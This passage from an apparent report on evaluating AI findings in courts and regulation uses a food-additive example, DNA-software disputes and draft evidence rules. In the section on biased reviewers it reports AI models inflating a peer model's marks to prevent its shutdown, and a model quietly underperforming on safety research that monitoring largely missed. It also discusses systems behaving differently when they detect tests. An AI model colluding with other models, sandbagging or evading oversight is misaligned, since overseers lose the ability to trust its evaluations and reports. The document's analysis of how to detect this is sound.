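None of these experiments gave the models different evidence, though doing so may be the most useful change in a case like the additive one. If two systems analyse the same 4,000 measurements and one laboratory recorded its doses in the wrong units, both may repeat the error, however differently their developers built them. A second system that analysed measurements from other laboratories would avoid that error. It should also give its answer before anyone shows it the first system's answer.

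A crude test can then be more useful than an accurate AI system. Suppose a feeding study comes out positive for 75% of harmful additives and 20% of harmless ones. The study is much less accurate than the second AI system. But if its mistakes are unrelated to the first system's, a positive result raises the probability of harm from 67% to 88%. Agreement from the second AI system, which repeats 60% of the first system's false alarms, raises it only to 75%.

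### Measuring shared mistakes without an answer key

All these correlations come from questions with known answers. When the answer isn't known, an institution can observe only how often the systems agree. Two systems that agree on 95% of additives might both be right about nearly all of them, or they might share many mistakes.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two systems give opposite answers on 20% of additives, one of them must be wrong each time, so at least one has an error rate of 10% or more. Agreement cannot set an upper limit on their error rates.

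Statisticians have tried to address this problem by estimating each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement among judges. The best-known method, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, assumes that judges' mistakes are unrelated once the true answer is fixed. If several judges share a mistake, the method can overestimate their reliability because they agree. In Kohli's main test it was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote, though it did slightly better than the vote at choosing an explanation. Even weighting the models by their true accuracy, which requires an answer key, raised the main result only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

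The regulator could instead run both systems on additives whose effects toxicologists have already established. Suppose it tests 900 harmless additives, the first system raises 45 false alarms and the second repeats 27 of them. The second system then repeats 60% of the first's false alarms, as in the example, but with so few false alarms the true rate could plausibly be from 45% to 73%. Agreement between the systems would therefore raise the probability of harm to between 71% and 80%.

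A study of 100 harmless additives would produce only about five false alarms from the first system, far too few to show how often the second system repeats them. A test that gives a rough error rate for each system can therefore still show almost nothing about how much their errors overlap.

### When two programs disagree about the same DNA

When two systems disagree, someone has to decide what the disagreement means. A federal drug case in California shows how hard that can be, even when the programs follow rules that people wrote. The defendant had asked for DNA tests on drug packaging, and one plastic bag carried a faint mixture that appeared to come from two people. Analysts ran the results through TrueAllele, the program at issue in *State v. Pickett*, and through STRmix. These are the two most widely used programs of their kind in the United States.

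Both programs' results favoured the defendant, but by very different amounts. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, reports that STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 in favour of the defendant not having contributed to the mixture. TrueAllele's ratio was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the comparison population.

Thompson went through the profile one genetic location at a time and found several reasons for the programs' different results. The programs used different statistical models and settings, and made different estimates of each contributor's share of the mixture. TrueAllele also used what Thompson calls an ad hoc procedure to assign ratios at some locations. Another cause was the *analytic threshold*, the height below which a laboratory ignores a peak in the DNA profile because it might be background noise. The laboratory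 that used STRmix ignored peaks below 40 units, while TrueAllele used much fainter ones. Thompson concluded that such programs rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions".

TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, put the gap down to the amount of data. In *Commentary on* (2023), a letter about Thompson's article, Perlin, Butt and Wilson report that TrueAllele used 210 peaks and STRmix only 24. They reran STRmix at thresholds from 0 to 90 units, with these results among others:

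| Program and threshold | Peaks used | Ratio in favour of the defendant's not having contributed |
|---|---|---|
| STRmix, 90 units | 11 | 3.35 |
| STRmix, 40 units (as reported in the case) | 24 | 24 |
| STRmix, 20 units | 38 | 30.5 million |
| STRmix, 10 units | 54 | 4.8 million |
| TrueAllele (lowest ratio reported in the case) | 210 | 1.2 million |

Perlin and colleagues conclude that STRmix gives about the same answer as TrueAllele when STRmix has more data. Their figures support them on the main point, although the ratio did not rise steadily and fell when the threshold dropped from 20 units to 10. They also reject the description of TrueAllele's procedure as ad hoc, saying that a validation study supports the procedure.

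*Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023), the STRmix group's reply, argues that the two programs' results agreed on what mattered, because both supported excluding the defendant, and that different inputs were bound to produce different ratios. Rerunning STRmix with a threshold of 25 units gave a ratio of about 125,000, much closer to TrueAllele's. But when the group lowered the threshold to 10 units and assumed three contributors, the ratio was only 4. The group saw no sign of a third person in the profile and ran that version to show how much an unjustified assumption could weaken the evidence.

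The two sides disagree most sharply about whether courts should see results like these. Thompson recommended that analysts repeat the calculation at different thresholds and report any large differences, and TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, wants courts to see how STRmix's ratio changes with the threshold. The STRmix letter objects that laboratories set the threshold when they validate their equipment, and that changing it during a case encourages analysts to look for a result they like. It adds that a range of ratios cannot show which one is right, and compares the programs to two weather forecasters. If their forecasts differ, a listener learns only that forecasts can differ, and needs each forecaster's record to know which to believe.

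The objection about shopping is a good reason to choose the thresholds before running the program and to report every result, but a weaker reason not to run the program at all. A judge would learn from the extra results that this ratio depends heavily on how the laboratory treats faint peaks, though not which ratio is right.

All three parties to this argument had some connection to the outcome, so a judge could not settle it by relying on a disinterested one. In *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin*, Thompson (2023) confirms consulting for the prosecution, which wanted the DNA evidence excluded, but without testifying or writing a report. The other two letters come from people associated with the competing programs.

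### What could the judge conclude?

According to the STRmix letter, the court held a hearing on whether to admit the evidence but never ruled. Perlin and colleagues report that the prosecutor dropped the more serious charge, which was connected to the DNA, and that the defendant accepted a plea agreement.

If the rest of the evidence were evenly balanced, it would be enough for a judge who did have to decide that both programs' results counted against the defendant's DNA being on the bag. But suppose other evidence had made it 99% likely that the DNA was there. A ratio of 24 against would reduce that to 80%, while a ratio of 1.2 million against would reduce it to about one in 12,000, so the programs would support opposite conclusions.

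The judge also could not multiply the two ratios together as if they came from separate tests. Both programs analysed the same sample, so any problem with the sample would affect both ratios. The STRmix letter mentions doubts about how the bag had been stored and handled.

It is more useful to ask which program has proved accurate on samples like this one. *Probabilistic Genotyping Systems for Low-Quality and Mixture Forensic Samples*, guidance for judges from the Federal Judicial Center, the US federal courts' research and education agency, says that different programs can give contradictory results on the same sample. It advises judges to look for validation specific to the quality and complexity of the sample in the case. Here that would mean tests on faint two-person mixtures whose contributors the laboratory already knew.

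*A tale of two PG systems* (2024) compares both programs on 48 mock samples containing DNA from two to four people. The programs reached the same conclusion in about 91% of 152 comparisons. In 12 of the 14 exceptions, only one program found the evidence inconclusive. In the other two, one program's result supported a person's presence in the mixture and the other's counted against it. The ratios differed most when a person had contributed very little DNA, and they moved closer together when researchers reran some samples through STRmix with a threshold of 10 units.

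A judge with those results could treat a disagreement over a faint sample as a known weakness of the method rather than proof that either program was broken. The judge might then accept, without relying on either figure, that the evidence favoured the defendant. If neither side could show accurate results for samples this faint, even that conclusion might not be justified.

Outside the laboratory, STRmix and TrueAllele gave opposite results in *New York v. Hillary*, another criminal case. The STRmix letter gives STRmix's ratio as about 300,000 for scrapings from under the victim's fingernails, and quotes an email in which Perlin wrote that TrueAllele had found no statistical support for a match with the suspect.

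Thompson could trace the disagreement location by location because both programs break a DNA profile down that way. Nobody could do that with two neural networks that gave different results for the additive. But the regulator could change the input, as the developers did, and rerun each AI system on the other's data. If both systems produced the same result from the same data, the dispute would be about which measurements to use, and toxicologists could argue about that. If their results still differed, the cause would lie in the systems, and the regulator would need their track records on similar additives to choose between them.

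### Reviewers that may favour one answer

Besides making honest mistakes, the second system might favour a particular verdict. Research published in 2026 on "peer preservation" found that some AI models gave another model better marks than it deserved when a poor mark would have led to that model's shutdown. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research than on comparable tasks without disclosing it, and that the company's monitoring had mostly missed this.

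Neither result shows that an AI system would bias its verdict on a food additive, but a small bias would matter. Suppose the second system's mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, except that it endorses 30% of the findings it would otherwise have rejected. Its agreement then raises the probability of harm to 85% instead of 97%. If it rejects the finding, the probability still falls to 17%, because a bias towards endorsing findings can't explain a rejection.

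Adding reviewers with the same bias would not remove it. To test for bias, the regulator could give the reviewer findings that the regulator knows to be false, labelling some as the work of a human scientist and others as the work of an AI system. If the reviewer approved more of the findings labelled as AI work, the regulator could hide the source of real findings. The regulator could also vary the stated consequences of a rejection to see whether they affect the reviewer's decisions. These tests would miss a reviewer that behaved differently when it could tell that a case was real.

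## What do reproducibility and testing requirements prove?

An opponent who doubts the additive finding may ask the proponent to reproduce it or to show that the system has passed tests. At least four procedures could satisfy such a request, and each leaves different errors undetected.

| Procedure | What it asks about the additive finding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same system again on the same data | Does the system still report harm? | Any mistake it makes every time |
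| Use another method or new data | Does other evidence also point to harm? | Mistakes that both approaches share |
| Validate the system on additives with known effects | How often is it wrong about additives like those? | Mistakes peculiar to this additive |
| Score its predictions against later events | How often have its forecasts come true? | Mistakes on questions that events never settle |

The usual names for the first two procedures add to the confusion. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou et al., 2025) quotes definitions from the ACM, a professional society for computer scientists. The ACM calls a computed result *reproducible* if an independent group can get it again with the original materials, and *replicable* if the group can get it with its own materials. Guidance for US federal agencies from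 the White House science office, OSTP (2025), swaps the two words. A developer that reran its system and got the same answer could truthfully call the finding reproducible, while a federal agency might take that word to mean that a different method had also found harm. Here, *reproducibility* means only getting the same result again from the same system and inputs.

### One calculation, three answers

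In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a judge of the Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County, New York, tried rerunning an AI calculation. Susan Weber managed her nephew's trust, which included a house in the Bahamas. The nephew argued that she should have sold the house years earlier and invested the money. His expert witness, Charles Ranson, estimated what the delay had cost and used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to cross-check the figures. At the hearing, Ranson could not recall what he had typed into Copilot or say what sources it had relied on.

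The judge asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. One court computer gave $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's figure, and two others gave $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. The judge accepted that these differences were not large, but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" called Copilot's reliability into question.

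The three answers were within about 0.3% of each other, a difference that would hardly matter in an award of damages. But the variation showed that Copilot was not working like a spreadsheet, which would have returned the same figure every time. Comparing the answers could not establish which was right, if any, because that would have required someone to do the calculation from the fund's published returns.

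Rerunning Copilot could not have revealed the worst problems in Ranson's work, even if it had given identical answers on every computer. He had counted losses from 2004, more than three years before the trust owned the house, and his second report ignored the $485,000 that the trust received when it sold the house in 2022. The judge had rejected Ranson's figures for such reasons before discussing Copilot.

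The court also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it, and that the evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing, where New York courts ask whether a method is generally accepted in its field. Goldman, in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, thinks a special rule was unnecessary because expert witnesses already have to explain their methods. An expert who used a spreadsheet would probably have to hand it over so that the other side could check the numbers. But if the expert used a chatbot, handing over the question may not be enough for the other side to reproduce the answer.

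### Why answers vary between runs

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

Language models often give different outputs when the same prompt is repeated at temperature zero, the setting that should make every run identical. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports such repeats with two small models that are now dated. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%.

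The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101. Real computers keep many more digits, but the order of the additions can still change the result slightly. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that results vary mainly because demand does. A company's servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change how the computer groups its additions.

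If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding hardly affects token probabilities close to 0 or 1, but can affect those between 0.2 and 0.8 a good deal.

For the additive, a change in the verdict matters much more than a change in the wording. Suppose a regulator runs the system 100 times and gets "harmful" 60 times and "harmless" 40 times. At least 40 of those runs must be wrong. If all 100 runs return "harmful", they may all be right or all be wrong. Reruns can therefore prove that a system is unreliable on a question but not that it is reliable, because a mistake caused by bad data, for example, can recur in every run.

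A proponent can also make a system look steadier than it is by setting the temperature to zero. At that setting, a model that gives "harmful" a probability of 51% and "harmless" 49% will answer "harmful" almost every time. The regulator should ask for the probabilities, or for runs at the temperature people normally use. It should also try small changes to the question. In the drift experiments, such changes raised the share of distinct outputs at temperature zero from 24% to 57% for GPT-4o-mini and from 9% to 27% for Llama.

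Rerunning is better at catching a proponent who has altered a result or picked an unusual one. Suppose the proponent submits a "harmful" report and the regulator then gets "harmless" in all 50 reruns. If the system produced "harmful" one time in ten, the chance of getting 50 "harmless" results in a row would be only 0.5%. Either the submitted report was a very rare output, or someone changed the report, the data or the system.

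### What someone has to keep

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) lists what researchers should record. For the additive, the list would include the exact model version, the date, the settings, every prompt, the data and the tools the system could use. The tools matter because many AI systems search databases or run other programs while they work. If a toxicology database has changed since March, the same model with the same prompt may now work from different information. Baltes and colleagues also want the record to separate what the model wrote from what its tools returned, so that a reader can tell where an error came from.

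Even researchers who publish their materials often leave out too much for others to rerun their studies. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 studies of language models from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen used OpenAI models and supplied materials that looked usable, but only five of those were complete enough to run. None of the five studies' results could be fully reproduced, and only two seemed partly reproducible. Five is a small sample, but these researchers had chosen to share their work, and a company in the middle of a lawsuit has less reason to help.

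A complete record can still fail to settle the question in dispute. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, describes an organisation in which one AI agent reads confidential documents about a deal and another sends messages to a trading desk. A tamper-proof log can show that both events happened without showing whether information from the documents reached the traders. Similarly, the additive system's log might show that the system opened a study the journal later retracted, but not whether that study affected the finding. The regulator could find out by removing the study and running the system again, if the system still exists.

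Developers regularly withdraw old models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, less than two years after releasing it, and its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research among the drawbacks of retiring models. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A court could therefore ask it to bring a retired model back, but the promise does not bind other developers.

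OpenAI labels its models' answers with a "fingerprint" that identifies the configuration that produced them. Baltes and colleagues explain that users can compare fingerprints to detect a change but cannot use one to return to the earlier configuration. Running the developer's newer model instead would provide only a second result from a closely related system.

A regulator could avoid much of this trouble by requiring the proponent to deposit a working copy of the system with a neutral custodian when first submitting the finding. This is easier with models whose weights are public, because anyone can store a copy and use a *checksum*, a short code calculated from the file, to confirm that nobody has altered it. Rounding may still make the answers vary, but the regulator can repeat the analysis as often as it likes.

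### When another study fails to find the harm

A separate study can test the claim itself without access to the AI system. For example, the feeding study from the discussion of second opinions detects 75% of harmful additives and raises a false alarm for 20% of harmless ones. A negative result would lower the probability of harm from 67% to 38%, which makes the finding doubtful but falls well short of refuting it.

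A weaker study would give the regulator much less evidence. Suppose the manufacturer pays for a small one that detects harm in only 30% of harmful additives and raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones. It will probably come out negative whether or not the additive is harmful, so a negative result lowers the probability of harm only from 67% to 60%. The manufacturer could still announce that independent scientists had failed to reproduce the finding. The regulator should ask how likely the study was to detect real harm before giving such an announcement any weight.

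New data are not always available. Economists could test the finding about the twelve-year-old merger with another statistical method, but they would probably have to use the same price records, and any gap in those records would affect both results.

### What 300 correct answers prove

Validation produces the most precise-looking numbers of the four procedures. If a system makes no mistakes in 300 independent test cases, its error rate on cases of that type is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A system with a 1% error rate has a 0.99 probability of getting each case right, so its chance of getting all 300 right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher error rate would make a perfect score even less likely.

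A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of cases, although it breaks down when there are only a few.

| Test cases, with no mistakes | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single mistake in 300 cases raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and three mistakes raise it to 2.6%.

Suppose the system correctly clears 300 additives that toxicologists know to be harmless. Its false-alarm rate is then below about 1%. If it still detects 90% of harmful additives, a "harmful" report has a likelihood ratio of at least 90. If we assume, as before, that 10% of such additives are harmful, the probability that the disputed additive is harmful rises to at least 91%. If only 1% are harmful, the minimum is 48%, so even a perfect score on 300 cases might not satisfy a civil court.

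The 300 cases also have to be independent. If they come from 30 chemical families, and the system tends to get a whole family right or a whole family wrong, the study effectively has closer to 30 cases than 300. The upper limit on the error rate is then about 10%.

The manufacturer may have a better argument if its additive has an unusual structure that only three of the 300 test additives share. Three correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 63% on such additives.

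### Testing a system beyond the answer key

For most scientific questions, the known answers in a validation study are ones that people have worked out, so the study does not test a system on the questions institutions most need help with, which are those people cannot answer. A system that correctly identifies 300 effects that toxicologists detected may still be poor at identifying effects too subtle for them. The known answers may also be wrong, as some of the specialists' answers were in the physics test that OpenAI's Astra took. If 2% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect system will appear to make mistakes 2% of the time.

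A regulator can avoid part of this problem by creating cases whose answers it knows. It could make many copies of real health records and shuffle the data on who ate the additive, which would remove any real link with disease. In half of the copies, it could then add a slight artificial increase in liver disease among people recorded as eating the additive. The regulator would know which copies contained an effect, even if no human analyst could find it. Running the system on all the copies would measure how well it detects effects like the artificial one, although a real effect might look quite different.

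A system might also behave differently when it can recognise a test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Engineers designed the software to do this, but an AI system could learn to treat tests differently from real cases without anyone intending it.

Suppose the test additives are presented in tidy files with no company's name on them. If the system's false-alarm rate is 1% on those files and 20% on real files, the probability of harm calculated from the validation study will be 91% when it should be 33%. Adding more test files would only make the regulator more confident in the wrong number. The regulator would do better to slip known cases into the system's ordinary workload, in the same format. These cases should also come from unpublished studies, because a system may have memorised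 published results during training.

### Scoring predictions

No system can memorise the result of an experiment that nobody has done yet. The regulator could ask the AI system to predict the results of forthcoming feeding studies on other additives, then check its predictions against them. The developer would have to register every prediction in advance, because otherwise it could publish only the successful ones.

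A common way to score such predictions is the *Brier score*, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A system that always assigns a probability of 90% scores 0.09 on average if the predicted events happen 90% of the time. If they happen only 70% of the time, the system's overconfidence raises its average score to 0.25, the same as it would get by assigning 50% every time.

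Track records have two weaknesses that matter to public bodies. First, acting on a prediction can make it impossible to find out whether the prediction was right. If a system predicts that an additive will cause 500 cases of liver disease, the regulator bans the additive and no cases appear, the ban may have worked or the prediction may have been wrong. Second, a track record applies only to the version of the system that made the predictions. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 only 22 months after its release, so no track record for that model could have covered a longer period.

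### Reproducibility as a government rule

In May 2025 the US government adopted reproducibility as a formal standard for its own science. Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, sets nine conditions for the science that federal agencies conduct and manage, including that it be reproducible and subject to unbiased peer review.

The order directs officials to weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance, with replicability as one of several considerations, so agencies need not ignore every study that falls short. Agencies must also publish the data and models behind influential findings where practicable, including source code, except for confidential business information. An agency that relied on a company's AI system might therefore have little to publish.

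A senior political appointee in each agency oversees complaints that officials have broken these rules. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If an agency restricted the additive because of an AI finding that nobody could reproduce, the manufacturer would have to sue under some other law.

The order was still in use in mid-2026. OSTP asked agencies for plans by August 2025 and for annual reports starting in September 2026. NIH, the main US funder of medical research, repeats OSTP's definitions of reproducibility and replicability in its plan, *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025). The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the agencies' plans mostly continued or expanded existing policies, despite the order's language of reform.

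Supporters see the order as a response to the "reproducibility crisis", the discovery that many published results do not hold up when other scientists repeat the work. In CEI's *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, Marlo Lewis of the free-market think tank calls the order "a sea-change in national policy". The National Association of Scholars' *NAS Endorses "Restoring Gold Standard Science" Executive Order* predicts that the order will help ensure that the research the government uses provides true knowledge.

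Other scientists share the goal but worry about applying the conditions to one study at a time. In *A Response to OSTP Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science*, Lupia, Goodman and colleagues (2025) point out that the studies linking smoking to lung cancer might not individually meet all the conditions, although together they do. If eight independent studies of an additive each had a likelihood ratio of only 2, their combined ratio would be 256. That would raise the probability of harm from 10% to 97%, but an official who rejected each study as too weak would leave it at 10%.

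Lupia and colleagues also want critics of a scientific claim to meet the same standards as its supporters. Under that rule, a manufacturer could not dismiss the additive finding as irreproducible by citing a feeding study that was unlikely to detect harm.

Harsher critics say officials are already using the order to discard sound evidence. Gehrke and Pacenza (2026), in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising "Gold Standard" Suppression*, cite the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) March 2026 proposal to weaken limits on ethylene oxide, a toxic gas, in the name of "gold standard science". The agency called the evidence behind the existing limits outdated. Gehrke and Pacenza reply that industry paid for the few newer studies suggesting lower toxicity, and that many other recent studies confirm the gas causes cancer. They also object to a government web page that now says studies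 "have not ruled out" a link between infant vaccines and autism. Decades of research have found no such link, and no number of studies could rule one out with certainty.

Some of the criticism concerns who applies the standards. In *A Not So Happy Anniversary*, Barbati-Dajches (2026) argues that the order has weakened policies that help government scientists work independently. Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* compares the order's disclosure requirements to an EPA rule from the first Trump administration that limited the agency to studies with publicly available data. Such a rule can exclude good health research, because medical records are often confidential.

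The order has not prevented officials from breaking its principles either. The Wildlife Society contrasts the order's promise of unbiased peer review with a January 2026 court ruling against the energy secretary, Chris Wright. The judge found that Wright had skirted the law by assembling a small group of like-minded scientists, who wrote a report playing down the consensus on climate change.

Many of these examples come from the administration's opponents, and the agencies might have made the same decisions without the order. But officials can interpret "reproducible" to suit the result they want. They could reject the additive finding because two runs of the system produced different text, or defend it with 100 identical runs at temperature zero, without showing in either case whether the additive harms anyone. A rule would be harder to abuse if it specified the test a finding must pass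 and, before anyone ran it, what result would count as a failure.

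## Who must prove an AI finding reliable, and who loses if nobody can?

Even after experts have testified, a second AI system has given its verdict and the regulator has rerun the first system many times, nobody may know whether the additive is harmful. The court or regulator still has to decide, and the *burden of proof* is the rule that determines which side loses if a point is not proved. On the same evidence, the manufacturer would pay nothing if the consumer had to prove harm and couldn't, but would pay if it had to prove safety and couldn't. The choice of rule doesn't make the finding any more likely to be true.

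The burden of proof determines who loses when nobody can show whether an AI finding is reliable. Whether that burden falls on the right party depends on how harmful it would be to accept an unreliable finding compared with rejecting a reliable one.

### When is 67% enough?

Let *a* be the cost of acting on a false finding, *b* the cost of failing to act on a true one, and *p* the probability that the finding is true. Over many similar cases, acting costs (1 − *p*) × *a* on average, and not acting costs *p* × *b*. Acting is cheaper when

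*p* > *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

If there is a 67% chance that the additive is harmful, banning it is right only if a wrongful ban would cost less than twice as much as a missed harm. For example, if leaving a harmful additive on sale would cause illness costing £30 million, the regulator should ban it if a wrongful ban would cost £50 million, but not if it would cost £70 million.

| Cost of a wrongful ban compared with a missed harm | Ban if the probability of harm exceeds |
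|---|---|
| One fifth as much | 17% |
| The same | 50% |
| Twice as much | 67% |
| Ten times as much | 91% |

A *standard of proof* sets how probable a claim must be before it counts as proved, so it implies a view about how bad each kind of mistake is. The ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not" treats accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one as equally bad. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes convicting an innocent person ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, which implies a threshold of about 91%, although courts generally refuse to put a number on the criminal standard.

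People who accept the formula can still disagree about what goes into it. Someone has to compare, on a single scale, the money a ban costs the manufacturer's owners and workers with the liver damage a missed harm causes other people.

The formula also needs a probability, which the regulator may not have. Suppose the regulator can say only that the probability of harm is between 15% and 67%, because nobody knows how common harmful additives are. If a wrongful ban is less than about 18% as bad as a missed harm, a ban is right at any probability in that range. If it is more than twice as bad, a ban is wrong throughout the range. Between those limits, the formula can't determine whether to ban, and whoever has the burden of proof loses.

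### Proving reliability before the finding is heard

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party that calls an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. The rule governs *admissibility*, which is whether the court will consider the evidence at all. If the evidence is admitted, its weight is decided later.

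The Supreme Court's decision in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) suggests how the additive finding might fare. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies in which researchers had injected infant mice with massive doses. The trial judge excluded the experts' opinions, and the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion. It held that a judge may find too great a gap between the data and the conclusion, and need not accept that the two are connected just because an expert says so. A toxicologist who testifies that "the system found a pattern" offers little more than the system's unexplained output.

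Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a party might try to avoid it by offering an AI system's output alone, or through a technician who typed in the question and printed the answer. Draft Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to the output. Under the May 2026 redraft, the proponent would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but "in exceptional circumstances" the judge could rely on other proof. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules chose this over one version that always required an expert to establish reliability and another that also required an expert at trial. Its members thought validation tests might one day be enough without an expert.

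An expert can't explain how a system reached a finding if nobody knows. The committee's draft note would have judges exclude most such findings unless an expert shows how the machine was trained and the proponent establishes a low error rate. "Explain" would then mean describing how the developer built and tested the system. The draft is also slightly inconsistent. Its text would let a judge accept validation studies without an expert, but the note's passage on inexplicable systems mentions only proof through an expert. A consumer who had a good validation study but no money for an expert could not be sure of getting the finding admitted.

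The consumer might also lack the study, because the developer might not allow the tests. Or the study might include too few additives like the disputed one. In either case, the court would exclude the finding whether or not it was true.

Because admissibility is all or nothing, a tiny difference in the judge's confidence can decide the case. Suppose the judge is 51% sure that the validation study is sound. If it is sound, the probability of harm is 67%. If the system is worthless, the probability is 10%, because that is the share of such additives that are harmful. The weighted average is about 39%. A positive result from the feeding study described earlier raises that to about 70%, so the consumer can prove that the additive is harmful.

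If the judge is only 49% sure of the validation study, the AI finding is almost as informative, but the rule excludes it. Without it, the same feeding study raises the probability from 10% to only 29%, and the consumer loses.

The case for such a strict rule is that jurors might give the output far more weight than it deserves, with no witness to cross-examine. The committee accepts in its note that AI output may be harder to challenge at trial than an expert's opinion. It suggests that judges consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it, though nobody knows whether jurors would follow that instruction.

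### Who objects to Rule 707?

The committee received 59 written comments on the version it published in August 2025. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it, though not all of the opponents wanted the same outcome.

The US Department of Justice opposes Rule 707. Its representative told the committee that judges can already demand an expert, that courts had not yet seen the problem of parties offering AI evidence without one, and that the rule might cover technologies that courts use routinely. The American Bar Association also opposes the rule, calling it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

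Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, disagreed that the rule was premature. She said defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished software that copies a phone's contents from an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or works out who knows whom. Copying may not require an expert, but an expert would normally do the second kind of work. Andrea Roth, a law professor who advised the committee, pointed out that a judge could currently admit that kind of analysis through a lay witness without scrutinizing it under Rule 702.

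The American College of Trial Lawyers backs the rule for a similar reason. Its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* argues that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should meet the same standards. The Washington Legal Foundation, which promotes free enterprise, shares the aim, but its *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that the published text would let in more unreliable testimony. The concern makes sense, since a rule that sets out how to admit AI output without an expert could encourage parties to try it. The redraft partly addresses this concern by making an expert the norm.

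Admitting a finding leaves open how the other side can challenge it. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether anyone can meaningfully test the evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. That question may matter more to the additive's manufacturer than the admissibility test. The manufacturer could win a pre-trial argument on paper about the validation study's weaknesses, but if it lost, it might have nobody to question about them in front of the jury.

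Others object to borrowing the rule for human experts at all. Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) urged the committee to write standards for machines instead of making judges translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses". The committee answers that the same output would then face one test when an expert relied on it and another when no expert did. That is a real difficulty, but keeping the old wording is a problem too, because "reliable principles and methods" is much vaguer when applied to a model with several billion weights than to a toxicologist.

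The committee wanted further study, so it scheduled a symposium with technologists and practising lawyers for October 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years, and officials may shelve the project before then. For now, an AI finding presented by an expert in federal court must satisfy Rule 702, while the admission of one presented without an expert depends largely on the judge.

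A companion draft on deepfakes, the fabricated recordings and images that AI can produce, splits the burden of proof between the two sides. The opponent would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that an item was fabricated. The proponent would then have to prove that it was more likely than not genuine. The Justice Department's representative asked how an opponent could produce that evidence if the fakes are undetectable. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, replied that there may be other clues, such as which device a file came from. Deepfake challenges are still rare in federal courts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 15 of 931 judges had faced one.

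A split burden might suit AI findings better than deepfakes, because an opponent has more ways to challenge them. The additive's manufacturer could make the first showing by demonstrating that the system still reports harm when the dose figures are shuffled. That test requires access to the system, so the court would have to order access before applying the rule.

### Treating AI output as hearsay

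Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different way to handle a police officer's testimony that a chatbot named the culprit. In the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, he proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI systems. *Hearsay* is, roughly, a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that its content is true. Courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions, so the officer usually can't testify that a neighbour named the culprit. Bellin argues that the existing framework is well suited to sorting good evidence from bad.

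The committee took the opposite view of hearsay, reasoning that the remedy is to cross-examine the speaker in court, which is impossible with an AI process. But Bellin's proposal doesn't depend on cross-examination. Many hearsay exceptions admit statements by people who never testify, because something else makes the statements trustworthy.

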